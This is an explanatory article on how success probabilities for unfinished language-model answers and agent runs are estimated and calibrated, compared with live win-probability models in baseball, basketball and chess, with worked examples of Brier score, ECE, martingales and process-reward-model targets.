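# Calibration of value estimates for incomplete model outputs and agent trajectories

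## What does it mean to put a probability on unfinished work?

A value estimate for unfinished work is the probability that the work will end in success, such as the probability that the team in front will win or that a half-written proof will turn out to be correct. Baumer, Matthews and Nguyen (2023), in *Big Ideas in Sports Analytics and Statistical Tools for Their Investigation*, trace the idea in baseball back to at least 1961, when George Lindsey calculated a team's chance of winning after each inning. Developers of language models now compute the same kind of probability for a model's unfinished answers, and use it to decide which answer to continue and which run to cut off.

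Baseball Savant, Major League Baseball's public statistics site, gives a 97% win probability to a home team that leads by four runs in the seventh inning with two outs and a runner on third. This is the share of teams in that situation that went on to win in the ten seasons from 2016 to 2025. The calculation does not account for who is playing.

Suppose a language model has written half of a proof. Someone restarts it eight times from that point, lets it finish each time, and finds that six of the eight proofs are correct. The estimate is 6/8, or 75%.

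The baseball figure comes from many different games that fit the same description, while the proof figure comes from repeated attempts to finish one half-proof. Eight attempts are also very few. If the real chance of a correct ending were one in two, exactly six of eight endings would still be correct about 11% of the time. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats such a count as noisy evidence about an unknown probability, not as the probability itself.

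### Prefix, policy and success probability

A *prefix* is everything produced so far in an unfinished answer or agent run. For the proof, the prefix is the problem and the steps written up to the restart. An agent is a language model that takes actions, such as running commands or clicking through a website, and its prefix includes both its actions and the environment's replies.

Whatever continues from the prefix is the *policy*. The word comes from reinforcement learning, and *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) uses it in the usual way, for a rule that turns the history so far into the next action. A language model with its sampling settings is a policy. So is a chess engine, or a baseball team with its manager. The *success probability*, or value, of a prefix is then

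V(prefix) = P(success | prefix, policy)

which reads: the probability of success, given this prefix and given that this policy finishes the job. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, define it this way for mathematics problems, and Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, does the same for agents.

The value of unfinished work depends on the policy that will continue it, which people often leave out. A strong model may finish a partial proof that a weak model would get wrong, so the same text has a different value for each. In baseball win probabilities, the policy is implicit. Baseball Savant ignores who is playing, so the policy is in effect a mixture of all the teams that have been in that position. For a team leading by four runs, that mixture is probably slightly better than the league as a whole, because good teams lead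 by four more often.

A forecaster who knows tonight's pitchers would give a different probability for a baseball game than one who doesn't, and both forecasters could have excellent records. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, argues that every probability, even for a dice roll, depends on how somebody chose to describe the situation and on a method for turning that description into a number.

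For language models, the method is often a *reward model*, a network trained to score what another model writes. An outcome reward model scores only the finished answer, according to the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025). A *process reward model* (PRM) scores each step or prefix.

PRM scores usually lie between 0 and 1, but not all of them are success probabilities. Li and colleagues distinguish PRMs that estimate whether a prefix will lead to a correct answer from PRMs that detect mistakes. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) builds a PRM of the second kind. Its target is whether the prefix contains an error, so once a step is wrong, every longer prefix also counts as wrong. Such a PRM should rate a flawless opening to a very hard proof as error-free, though the probability of completing the proof may be 5%. A prefix that contains an error may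 still lead to the right answer if the model writing the solution later corrects it. Checking a mistake-detecting PRM's scores against final outcomes therefore tests it on something it wasn't trained to predict.

### Calibration and discrimination

Any single event either happens or does not, so Höltgen explains the difference between a forecast of 0.6 and a forecast of 0.9 by looking at many events together. About 60 of every 100 events forecast at 0.6 should occur, and about 90 of every 100 forecast at 0.9. This agreement between forecast and frequency is called *calibration*.

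*Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales* (Wilkinson and Ferro, 2026) points out that a single forecast can be compared with only one outcome, so only a collection of forecasts can be tested. *The Blown Lead Paradox* (Pipping-Gamón and Wyner, 2026) describes a basketball game in November 2019 in which the Chicago Bulls led the Los Angeles Lakers 85–67 in the third quarter. ESPN's live feed gave Chicago a 96.9% chance of winning, and Chicago lost. The loss does not make the 96.9% wrong, since about three in a hundred such forecasts should end in defeat.

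In an invented example, three forecasters each estimate the probability of success for ten half-written answers. The true probability is 0.8 for each of the first five answers and 0.2 for each of the other five. When all ten are completed, five succeed.

| Answer | Outcome | Informed | Constant | Inflated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | success | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| 2 | success | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
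| 3 | success | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| 4 | success | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| 5 | failure | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| 6 | success | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 7 | failure | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 8 | failure | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 9 | failure | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 10 | failure | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

The Informed forecaster is calibrated because four of the five answers it rates 0.80 succeed, as does one of the five it rates 0.20. The Constant forecaster rates every answer 0.50, the share of all answers that succeed (the base rate). It is also perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help anyone choose between answer 1 and answer 10. The Inflated forecaster ranks the answers correctly but rates every one too high. Its ratings add up to 7.75 expected successes, but only five answers succeed.

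The Constant forecaster lacks *discrimination*, the ability to rank cases that succeed above cases that fail. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen success had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. Random guessing scores 0.5. The Informed and Inflated forecasters both score 0.80, because AUROC depends only on the order of the forecasts. Neither could reach 1 here, even with the true probabilities, since an answer with an 80% chance of success sometimes fails.

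Two other measures look at the numbers themselves. The *Brier score* is the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome, with success coded 1 and failure 0:

Brier = (1/n) × Σ (forecast − outcome)²

The *expected calibration error* (ECE) sorts the forecasts into bins of similar values, takes the gap between average forecast and success rate in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by bin size:

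ECE = Σ over bins (cases in bin / n) × |average forecast − success rate|

For the Inflated forecaster, the four successes rated 0.95 each add 0.0025 to the Brier sum, and the failure rated 0.95 adds 0.9025. The success rated 0.60 adds 0.16, and the four failures rated 0.60 each add 0.36. The sum is 2.5125, so the Brier score, averaged over the ten forecasts, is 0.251. The ECE is 0.5 × |0.95 − 0.80| + 0.5 × |0.60 − 0.20| = 0.275.

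| Forecaster | Brier score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | 0.160 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Constant | 0.250 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Inflated | 0.251 | 0.275 | 0.80 |

Judged by ECE alone, the Constant forecaster ties with the Informed one. Park and colleagues warn of just this: a model that returns the same average for every input can bring a binned error to zero. The Brier score does separate the two, and it has a further virtue. If the true success probability is p and the forecast is c, the expected squared error is

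p(1 − p) + (c − p)²

The forecaster controls only the second term, which is smallest at c = p, so it does best by reporting its honest estimate of p. Hathidara uses this to train an agent's stated confidence. The first term is the remaining randomness in the outcome, which is why even a perfect forecaster's Brier score is usually above zero.

*Calibration in Context* (Resin, 2026) splits the average score into miscalibration minus discrimination plus uncertainty, where uncertainty is the score of the constant base-rate forecast. For the Inflated forecaster, this gives 0.091 − 0.090 + 0.250 = 0.251. Its ranking is perfect, but its probabilities are too high, and the resulting miscalibration cancels all the benefit of the ranking.

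Resin also gives a real example of what happens when researchers look only at calibration. Earlier work had praised a method of recalibrating image classifiers because its calibration error was low. Resin scored the method again on CIFAR-100, a benchmark of small pictures in 100 classes. On average across seven classifiers, it cut the miscalibration component by more than 90% but also cut accuracy from 77.5% to 48.3%.

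Which property matters more depends on the use. Picking the best of several candidates only requires ranking them correctly, as Park and colleagues point out, but deciding how much more computation to use requires accurate probabilities. Someone who wants a 99% chance of at least one correct ending from answer 10, whose true probability is 0.2, needs 21 continuations, but the Inflated rating of 0.60 would make six seem enough. Such inflation is common in practice. Park and colleagues tested a leading open PRM on solutions written by six language models to problems from the AIME, a US mathematics competition. They found ECEs between 0.24 and 0.51, mostly because the scores were too high. They find this unsurprising because a PRM's input does not identify the model that will continue the solution.

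Hathidara notes that a confidence score for a step can have a good AUROC because it reflects how well the attempt is going, but also because it reflects how easy the task is or how close the run is to ending. In ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, a predictor that used only the step number and output length reached an AUROC of 0.787, compared with 0.681 for the agent's own trained confidence.

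### Forecasts that change

A live forecast is a series of probabilities for one event, and each must equal the average of the possible next forecasts, weighted by how likely they are. Suppose a fair coin is flipped three times, and success means at least two heads. Before the first flip, the probability of success is 1/2. A head raises it to 3/4 and a tail lowers it to 1/4. These outcomes are equally likely, so the average next forecast is 1/2, the same as the current one. From 3/4, a second head raises the probability to 1 and a tail lowers it to 1/2, which again gives an average of 3/4.

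A *martingale* is a sequence whose expected next value, given what is known now, equals its current value. Its values can change sharply, as long as no one can predict which way they will move on average. If a feed's 60% forecasts tend to rise, they should have started above 60%. Foster and Stine (2021), in *Threshold Martingales and the Evolution of Forecasts*, apply the idea to professional basketball, where a five-point lead means little early in a game and a lot near the end. They note that the changes in a sound forecast average zero and are uncorrelated with one another.

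This requires more than calibration at each moment. Suppose a forecaster of the coin game correctly gives 3/4 or 1/4 after the first flip, but after the second forgets both results and always says 1/2. The forecasts are calibrated at each step, since three quarters of the games rated 3/4 succeed and so do half of those rated 1/2. But the sequence is not a martingale, because a forecast of 3/4 always falls to 1/2 at the next flip. Wilkinson and Ferro prove that a sequence of forecasts is calibrated in the stronger sense exactly when the sequence, with the outcome added at the end, is a martingale. Roughly, each new forecast must use at least the information behind the earlier ones.

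The true success probability of a growing answer also has this property. The value of a prefix is the average value of the longer prefixes that the policy might generate next, weighted by how likely it is to generate each. This holds only while the same policy generates the answer. If someone samples several next steps and keeps the best one, the policy has changed, and values under the old policy should rise on average.

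### How far the comparison with sport goes

A half-written answer is like a ball game in the ways the definitions above require, though less so in other ways. Both involve a sequence of events, a success or failure at the end, and a forecast that changes along the way. *Divergent Paths* (2026), for instance, trains a predictor on agent runs cut off at a random step, much as an analyst would train one on games stopped at a random inning.

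A win probability in a game depends on the policies of both sides, and the side that falls behind may change its pitcher or its tactics. A model writing an answer usually has no opponent, so a proof, for example, does not get harder because the model is doing well. Agents that bargain or compete are the exception.

The rules of baseball determine who won, whereas a language model in training succeeds when a verifier marks its answer correct. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the outcome reward this way, and *VeriGate* (2026) calls such rewards reliable provided the verifier is trustworthy. If it is not, an estimate can be perfectly calibrated for passing the check and badly wrong about whether the work is good.

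Nor does every answer reach an ending. A model may hit its limit on length, and *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) therefore forecasts three outcomes instead of two. At the largest limit its average forecast of correct answers came close to the observed share, while it predicted too few wrong answers and too many unfinished ones. Counting unfinished answers as failures would have hidden that error. (Chess, with its draws, is not strictly win-or-lose either.)

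The largest practical difference between sports and text may be in how one describes a position. In baseball, Baumer and colleagues count 24 basic states of an inning, from eight arrangements of runners and three possible numbers of outs. Even with the score and the inning added, the list of *game states*, the features a model uses to describe a position, is short enough that many of them recur often. Soccer and hockey are harder to divide into states because movement is continuous. Text is harder still, because two half-written proofs almost never match word for word, and there is no agreed short list of features for treating them as the same position. However, an engineer can restart a language model from the same prefix as often as the budget allows, which is also possible with a chess engine but not with a live baseball game.

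## How do baseball, basketball and chess models compute a live win probability?

The same baseball situations come up thousands of times, so an analyst can estimate a win probability by checking how those earlier games ended. This is harder in basketball, where the score and the clock change constantly, and nearly impossible in chess, where most positions after the opening are new. For basketball and chess, analysts mostly use formulas or fit curves to past results.

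### Counting past games

Albert's *Beyond Runs Expectancy* describes how George Lindsey used scoring records that his father kept for more than 6,000 half-innings in the 1959 and 1960 baseball seasons. (A half-inning is one team's turn at bat, which ends after three outs.) For each of the 24 combinations of outs and occupied bases, Lindsey calculated how often the batting team went on to score no runs, one run, two runs or more before the half-inning ended.

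Lindsey (1963), in *An Investigation of Strategies in Baseball*, paired these figures with a table of the chance of winning for each inning and score. The most valuable runs were those that tied the game or put the batting team ahead. Every other run was worth slightly less early in the game and much less near the end.

A table like Baseball Savant's estimates win probability as the share of past games won from the same state. This assumes that past games are a fair sample of how the current one might go, so a rule change can make the estimates inaccurate. Extra innings now begin with a runner on second base in the regular season but not in the postseason, so Baseball Savant tells users to select the ninth inning for postseason games in extra innings.

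Counting also works for basketball, but some game situations are too rare for it to be reliable. Maddox, Sides and Harvill (2022), in *Bayesian estimation of in-game home team win probability for college basketball*, group games by the home team's lead and the seconds played. They pool leads within two points of each other and times within three seconds, because some combinations of lead and time occurred only a few times, or never, in more than 30,000 games.

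### Working backward from the end

Instead of counting wins, an analyst can estimate what might happen on the next play and combine the possibilities. The calculation starts from the end of the game, where the result is certain, and moves back one play at a time:

value of a state = Σ (probability of each next state × value of that next state)

In the last half-inning of a tied game, the home team wins as soon as it scores, because it bats last. If it doesn't score, the game goes to extra innings, where each team has about a one in two chance of winning.

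In an invented example, every batter on the home team makes an out 70% of the time, walks 10%, hits a single 15% and hits a home run 5%. On a single, a runner on second or third scores and a runner on first moves to second. With two outs and the bases full, an out leads to extra innings, where the home team has a 50% chance, and anything else wins the game. The home team's chance of winning is 0.70 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 1 = 0.65. Calculating the value of having runners on first and second uses this 0.65, because a walk there fills the bases. The last column below uses Lindsey's counts instead of these invented rates.

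| Runners, with two outs | Calculation | Invented team | Lindsey's counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bases full | 0.70 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 1 | 0.650 | 0.665 |
| First and second | 0.70 × 0.5 + 0.10 × 0.650 + 0.20 × 1 | 0.615 | 0.605 |
| Second only | 0.70 × 0.5 + 0.10 × 0.615 + 0.20 × 1 | 0.612 | 0.606 |
| First only | 0.70 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.615 + 0.05 × 1 | 0.554 | 0.557 |
| None | 0.70 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.554 + 0.05 × 1 | 0.538 | 0.534 |

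The two-out values are used to calculate the one-out values, which are then used to calculate the values with nobody out. At the start of the half-inning, the invented team has a 62.5% chance of winning, compared with 62.7% from Lindsey's counts.

The agreement is much worse in some other states. With one out and the bases full, the invented team's chance is 75.5%, while Lindsey's counts give 84.9%. In real baseball with fewer than two outs, a runner on third can often score on a play that puts the batter out, but the invented rules don't allow this. Backward calculation gives exact probabilities only for the game as the analyst has encoded it. In *Exploring the difficulty of estimating win probability*, Brill, Yurko and Wyner (2025) name carefully encoding a sport's rules as one of the main difficulties, along with estimating the probability of each transition. They use the method on a toy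 version of football because it gives them the true win probability in every state.

Lindsey's table also shows why the play that gives the best chance of winning can differ from the one that brings the most runs on average. In a sacrifice bunt, the batter accepts an out to move a runner from first to second. With nobody out, a successful bunt lowers expected runs from 0.81 to 0.67. But in a tied last half-inning, the home team's win probability falls only from 69.8% to 69.5%, because one run wins the game.

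Baumer and colleagues give an example from the defense's side. With runners on first and third and nobody out, the home team scores at least once 87% of the time. Deliberately walking the next batter fills the bases and lowers that chance to 82%, although it raises the expected number of runs. They call the 87% the defense's chance of losing, but that figure omits losses in extra innings. With those included, the defense loses about 93.5% of the time without the walk and 91% with it. The comparison is also shaky because Lindsey had only 119 cases of the first state and 92 of the second.

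Some analysts have tried to replace the counts of runs with a standard probability formula. Albert tested the Poisson distribution, a common choice for counts of rare events, on all complete half-innings of the 2013 season. The batting team failed to score in 73.8% of them, close to Lindsey's 74.7% half a century earlier. The Poisson formula, using 2013's average of 0.46 runs per half-inning, gives only 63%. It would therefore put the home team's chance of winning at the start of a tied last half-inning at 69%, while the actual counts give 63%.

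A basketball game has far more plays, so analysts who chain transitions usually simulate games instead of working backward. Shirley's *A Markov Model for Basketball* defines 30 possible states by which team has the ball, how it got the ball and how many points the previous possession produced. The model is a *Markov chain*, meaning the next state depends only on the present one.

In a pilot with 18 of these states, Shirley simulated 1,000 games for each NBA team against an average opponent. The simulated winning percentages were off by about 3.3 wins in an 82-game season. But the transition probabilities came from the same season's statistics, so the simulation was tested partly on the data used to build it. The test also provides little evidence about whether the probabilities are right in the middle of a game.

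### Stern's formula for basketball

In 1994 the statistician Hal Stern proposed a formula that uses only the score and the time. *The implied volatility of a sports game* (Polson and Stern, 2015) shows how to derive it. Let t be the fraction of the game played and l the home team's lead. Stern treats the lead as *Brownian motion*, a random path whose changes over separate periods are independent and follow a normal distribution (a bell curve).

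Over a whole game the home team gains μ points on average, and the final margin has a standard deviation of σ. With a fraction 1 − t still to play, the home team should gain another μ(1 − t) points. The remaining variance is σ²(1 − t), so the remaining standard deviation is σ√(1 − t). The home team wins if the final margin is above zero, which has probability

p = Φ((l + (1 − t)μ) / √((1 − t)σ²))

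Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. Φ(0) is 0.50, for example, and Φ(1) is 0.84.

For basketball, Maddox and colleagues report, Stern suggested a μ of 5 or 6 points and a ratio μ/σ between 0.12 and 0.39, which matches home teams winning about 55% to 65% of games. The values μ = 5 and σ = 16 fit both suggestions and give the home team a 62% chance at the start. A 10-point home lead in a 48-minute NBA game then has these values:

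| Time left | Expected final margin | Remaining standard deviation | Home win probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 minutes | 13.75 | 13.86 | 84% |
| 12 minutes | 11.25 | 8.00 | 92% |
| 3 minutes | 10.31 | 4.00 | 99.5% |

The lead is the same each time, but the visitors have less and less time to erase it. If the visitors led by 10 with 36 minutes left, their chance of winning would be only 67%, because the home team could still expect to outscore them by almost four points.

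Stern checked the model on 493 NBA games from early 1992. *Winning a game by halftime* (Chatterjee, Handcock and Simonoff, 1995) compares the results with the model's predictions for evenly matched teams. Teams ahead after one, two and three quarters won 66.7%, 74.8% and 82.1% of the time, while the model predicts 66.7%, 75% and 83.3%.

The half-time figure can be worked out without a formula. A team that leads at half-time outscores its opponent in the second half about half the time, and then it wins. When the opponent outscores it, the opponent's second-half margin is equally likely to be larger or smaller than the lead. The leading team's chance of winning is therefore about 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4.

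This is good evidence that basketball scores behave roughly like a random walk, but weaker evidence for any particular win probability, because σ cancels out when the teams are evenly matched and the analyst looks only at who is ahead. A model with a σ twice too large could still get all three fractions right while badly underestimating the chance that a team with a 10-point lead wins.

The random-walk model can also estimate how likely a team is to keep its lead. The American Mathematical Society describes research in which a 10-point lead with about eight minutes left is 90% "safe", meaning that the trailing team has only a 10% chance of ever drawing level. In a random walk between equal teams, a team that draws level goes on to win half the time, so the leading team has a 95% chance of winning.

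Stern's assumption that μ is constant is doubtful. *Home Advantage in the NBA as a Game-Long Process* (2011) found that, in two seasons, home teams built up two thirds of their final advantage in the first quarter. It also found that home teams gained strongly in quarters they entered behind but did not extend leads they already had. If only a third of a 5-point advantage remains to be gained after the first quarter, the 84% in the table drops to 80%. The size of the advantage has also changed. In *The Advantage of Playing Home in NBA* (2016), home teams outscored visitors by an average of 3.3 points, and the difference appeared to be shrinking.

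Using the same drift μ for every game also leaves out differences in team strength. Analysts can correct this by giving each game its own μ. *Evaluating real-time probabilistic forecasts with application to National Basketball Association outcome prediction* (2020) does this in simulated games. Polson and Stern take μ from the betting market's point spread, which is the expected margin of victory.

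They apply the formula to the 2013 Super Bowl, in which Baltimore began as a 4-point underdog and led by 15 at half-time. With a σ of 10.6 points, the formula gives Baltimore a 96% chance of winning at that point. The betting market put the chance at about 90%, which would require a σ of about 14. The estimate therefore depends considerably on σ, though we can't tell from one game which estimate was right.

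The normal distribution fits poorly near the end of a game. With three quarters of the game left, the final margin is the sum of many scores, so a normal distribution describes it fairly well. With ten seconds left, there may be only one more shot, worth two or three points if it goes in. If the home team leads by 2 points then, the formula gives it a 98% chance of winning. But if the visitors have the ball and take a final three-point shot that succeeds one time in three, the home team's real chance is about 67%.

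Stern recognized that the model leaves out which team has the ball. Shirley's simulations suggest that this hardly matters early in a game but matters a great deal in the last few possessions. Polson and Stern also cite Rosenfeld, who found that extreme score changes are more common throughout the game than a normal distribution predicts. Rosenfeld replaced the normal distribution with a logistic one, which gives such changes a higher probability.

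### Fitting a curve to past results

Maddox and colleagues note that Stern's formula is the same as a probit regression, which passes a weighted sum of features through Φ to get a probability. The features are l/√(1 − t) and √(1 − t), and their weights are 1/σ and μ/σ. An analyst who doubts the random-walk assumption can choose other features and estimate their weights from past games.

The choice of features matters more than the technique. Foster and Stine recorded the score every 15 seconds in 4,622 NBA games. Their first model was a logistic regression whose only feature was the score difference, so it gave a 5-point lead the same win probability in the first quarter as with ten seconds left. In their second model, the weight on the score difference varied smoothly with time.

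Regression also makes it easy to add variables that Stern left out. *NBA In-Game Win Probability* (2013), from the sports statistics site Inpredictable, uses the point spread and possession. In that model, a 5-point underdog with the ball and a three-point lead at half-time has a 45% chance of winning, whereas Stern's formula, with μ = −5 and σ = 16, would give 52%. The fitted model evidently gives less weight to the lead, or more to the difference between the teams, than a random walk with constant drift would.

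Models can also give different live probabilities because their pre-game estimates come from different sources. For a Christmas game between Cleveland and Golden State, Inpredictable's *Judging Win Probability Models* (2018) started from a betting line that favored Golden State by five points. ESPN used its own team ratings, which favored Golden State more strongly.

Maddox and colleagues account for team strength by averaging the pre-game win probability with the live one, weighting the live one by the fraction of the game already played. At half-time the two count equally, so the estimate for either of two evenly matched teams cannot go above 75%, even if that team leads by 30 points. The method may still do well on average, because most games are closer than that, but it must underrate large leads.

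More flexible machine-learning methods don't assume any such formula. Baumer and colleagues describe an American football model by Lock and Nettleton that combines many decision trees. It uses the score, the time left, the position of the ball, the remaining timeouts and several other features. Such a model can learn that a feature matters only in certain situations.

A statistical win probability model has no built-in knowledge of the rules, so it has to learn everything from past games that ended in a win or a loss. Brill and colleagues warn that analysts tend to trust these models because they are flexible, even though all the plays in a game share one result, so each play adds less information than it seems to.

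### Wins, draws and losses in chess

Chess programs, known as engines, traditionally express an advantage in pawns. *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation*, from the developers of the engine Leela Chess Zero, explains that a one-pawn change does not always affect the likely result by the same amount. A side one pawn behind can often still draw, while a side two pawns behind usually loses, but going from ten pawns behind to eleven makes no difference.

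A probability is a better scale, but a chess game has three possible results. Until July 2019, Leela counted each draw as half a win, as DeepMind's AlphaZero had done. This gives an expected score, which doesn't show how likely a draw is. A position with a 2% chance of a win, 96% of a draw and 2% of a loss has an expected score of 0.5, and so does one with chances of 45%, 10% and 45%. A player who needs a win to take first place in a tournament would much prefer the second position.

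Stockfish, another leading engine, still displays its evaluation in pawns but has redefined the unit. An evaluation of +1.00 now means a 50% chance of winning, and 0.00 means equal chances for both sides and an almost certain draw. To get these probabilities, Stockfish's developers fit two curves to the results of games that the engine played against itself:

P(win) = 1 / (1 + e^((a − v)/b))

P(loss) = 1 / (1 + e^((a + v)/b))

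The rest is the probability of a draw. v is the engine's internal evaluation after it has searched ahead, and a is the evaluation at which it wins half its games. A smaller b makes the win probability change more sharply around a.

The latest values come from a developer's note of September 1, 2026, which appears in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504* (2026). For a typical middlegame, a is about 304 and b about 61. The displayed evaluation is v divided by a, which gives these chances:

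| Displayed evaluation | Win | Draw | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 0.7% | 98.7% | 0.7% |
| +0.50 | 7.5% | 92.4% | 0.1% |
| +1.00 | 50% | 50% | under 0.1% |
| +2.00 | 99.3% | 0.7% | under 0.1% |

A side evaluated at +1.00 wins half of these games and draws the other half, so the score does not mean an even chance of winning or losing.

The fit used 109 million positions from about 2 million games. Stockfish draws almost every game against an equal opponent from a balanced start, so the developers used openings that favor one side. About half the positions came from drawn games. The developers choose the values of a and b that make the observed results most probable, according to their note in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20240121-1145* (2024).

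The chance of winning from a given evaluation can depend on the stage of the game. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20200701-0533* (2020) records the first version, in which the developers made a and b depend on how many moves the players had made. They noted that an advantage of +1 was more likely to win early in the middlegame than late in the endgame. The January 2024 version still used the move number.

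Stockfish now uses material instead. It counts a pawn as 1, a knight or bishop as 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9, and adds these up for both sides, which gives 78 at the start. The values in the table are for a total of 58. An internal evaluation of 304 gives a 57% chance of winning with all the pieces on the board, but only 37% when each side has a rook and five pawns. Material is probably the better measure of how far a game has advanced, since by move 25 players may have exchanged most of their pieces or almost none.

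Choosing which positions to fit the curve to is a compromise. Next Chess Move's *Tweak and update the WDL model* raised the minimum material total from 10 to 17 because positions with very few pieces were making the curve less accurate for positions with more pieces.

The developers also have to refit the curves as the engine changes. The September 2026 update lowered *a* from 385 to 304, so a position that Stockfish had displayed as about +0.78 became +1.00, though the engine's choice of move did not change. In January, *a* had risen from 377 to 385, according to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260115-2119* (2026).

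Since July 2019, Leela's neural network has produced the win, draw and loss probabilities directly from the board position, without a separate curve. It can therefore give different probabilities to two positions with the same material and the same Stockfish evaluation.

LCZero's examples come from a match against Stockfish in the 17th season of the Top Chess Engine Championship. In game 53, Stockfish's evaluation was 0.00, meaning even, from move 22 onward. Leela put the chance of a draw below 50% until move 50 and gave both sides good chances to win. In game 71, Leela gave a draw near certainty from early on. Both games were drawn, so checking whether Leela's forecasts should have differed would take many more games with similar forecasts.

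### What the game states leave out

Baseball win probability tables usually ignore which players are in the game. Lindsey acknowledged that his calculations applied to a "mythical situation" in which everyone was average, and expected a shrewd manager to adjust for the actual players. For example, if the score is tied going into the last half-inning and the visitors' pitcher keeps 80% of half-innings scoreless instead of 74%, the home team's chance of winning falls from 63% to 60%. The best decision can also depend on the players. Baumer and colleagues cite evidence that a sacrifice bunt makes more sense when the batter is weak.

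The score and the clock are not enough to describe the last minutes of a basketball game, because teams start to play differently. A trailing team may foul on purpose to stop the clock and get the ball back, even though free throws give the opponent more points on average. According to the figures in Neal Foster's *basketball the random walk*, two free throws by an average NBA shooter are worth 1.55 points, compared with 1.12 for an ordinary possession.

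Trailing teams foul deliberately often enough to change the foul statistics. *Missed Fouls under Selective Review* (2026) estimated that the odds of a foul call were 33% higher in the last two minutes of close games, but the difference nearly disappeared in a follow-up analysis that excluded situations in which trailing teams tend to foul deliberately. *The Causal Effect of the Two-For-One Strategy in the National Basketball Association* (2024), which examines how teams time their shots at the end of a quarter, avoids the problem by excluding the fourth quarter, because games often look so different by then.

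According to Neal Foster, the news site FiveThirtyEight used a second model for the last 90 seconds of a basketball game. This model listed the possible sequences of possessions, with a probability for each number of points and for the time each possession would take. This is practical because so few possessions remain. The probabilities have to reflect who is shooting, since some players make about 40% of their free throws and others about 95%.

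Stockfish's win probabilities don't account for the time left on the players' clocks. The developers fit them to games between versions of Stockfish of nearly equal strength, in which each side starts with 60 seconds and gains 0.6 seconds per move. A person who is a pawn ahead with two seconds left may well lose, so win probabilities for human games need to be fitted separately. A contributor to *Stockfish has included WDL stats in engine output*, a discussion on a computer chess forum, pointed out that the probabilities depend on which features of a position the developers choose and which games they use.

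## How are success probabilities estimated for partial answers and agent runs?

Developers can estimate a prefix's success probability by sampling many continuations from it and calculating the fraction that succeed. Doing this for every answer a model writes would be slow and expensive, so developers usually do it on a training set and train a process reward model (PRM) to predict the result from the text alone. The number the PRM learns to predict for a prefix is the prefix's *target*. Developers can get targets by sampling continuations from each prefix, by copying an answer's final result to all of its prefixes, or by using the PRM's own estimate for the next prefix.

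### Rollouts

A *rollout* is a continuation sampled from a prefix to its end. If K of N rollouts reach the correct answer, the target is K/N. This target is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average, as long as the rollouts come from the policy that will finish the real answers. Its typical chance error, or standard error, is

√(p(1 − p)/N)

where p is the true success probability. At p = 0.5, eight rollouts have a standard error of about 0.18. Reducing it to 0.05 takes 100 rollouts.

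Math-Shepherd (2024) was an early method that used rollouts to train PRMs on mathematics without human labels. *AgentPRM* (Xi, Liao and colleagues, 2025) describes a rule from this line of work that sets the target to 1 if any rollout succeeds and 0 if none does. This is a reasonable test of whether a solution can still be rescued, but it doesn't estimate the probability of success. With 16 rollouts, a prefix with a 10% chance of success gets a target of 1 about 81% of the time. A PRM that learned these targets perfectly would therefore rate the prefix at about 0.81, and more rollouts would raise the rating further.

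### Inherited labels and bootstrapping

An *inherited label* is the final result of an answer, copied to every prefix of that answer. For each prefix, the label is the result of a single rollout, the continuation that the model wrote. It is therefore also an unbiased estimate of the prefix's success probability p, but its standard error is 0.5 when p = 0.5.

A PRM can learn good probabilities from inherited labels, which require no extra sampling. If 60% of similar prefixes end in success, the forecast with the lowest squared error is 0.6, even though every label is 0 or 1. Learning this takes many separate answers, because all the labels within one answer repeat the same result.

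*Bootstrapping*, which reinforcement learning researchers call temporal-difference learning, replaces the final result with the PRM's current estimate for the next prefix. This is like working backward from the end of a baseball game, except that the baseball analyst knows the probability of every next state, while bootstrapping uses only the one step that the model wrote.

A bootstrapped target usually varies less than an inherited label, because the next estimate draws on many earlier results. But it is biased whenever that estimate is wrong. Early in training most estimates are wrong, and only the last prefix before the end has a real result as its target. The PRM needs several rounds of training before that result affects its estimates for the first steps.

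In an invented example, a model solves an equation in five steps. The first two are correct, the third contains a sign error, and the last two carry it through to a wrong answer. The model sometimes catches the error when it continues from step 3, so the success probability after that step is still 0.20.

| Prefix ends after | True probability | Eight rollouts | Inherited label | PRM's current estimate | Bootstrapped target |
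|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 0.60 | 5/8 = 0.625 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Step 2 | 0.70 | 6/8 = 0.75 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Step 3 | 0.20 | 2/8 = 0.25 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Step 4 | 0.10 | 0/8 = 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Step 5 | 0 | finished, 0 | 0 | finished, 0 | 0 |

Only the rollouts show that the solution went wrong at step 3. The inherited labels give two good steps a 0, and other answers with the same opening would have to offset those labels. Bootstrapping lowers the estimate for step 3 from 0.50 to 0.30, closer to the truth. It also lowers the estimate for step 2 because the model happened to write a bad step next, even though that estimate was already too low. Under the any-success rule, the step with the sign error would get a 1.

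Rollouts require generating many extra steps, while the other two methods require none. If all steps are equally long, eight rollouts from each unfinished prefix take 8 × (4 + 3 + 2 + 1) = 80 extra steps for a five-step solution and 1,520 for a 20-step solution.

Xi and colleagues use a blend of bootstrapping and inherited labels, called generalized advantage estimation:

target = current estimate + λ × (next change) + λ² × (change after that) + …

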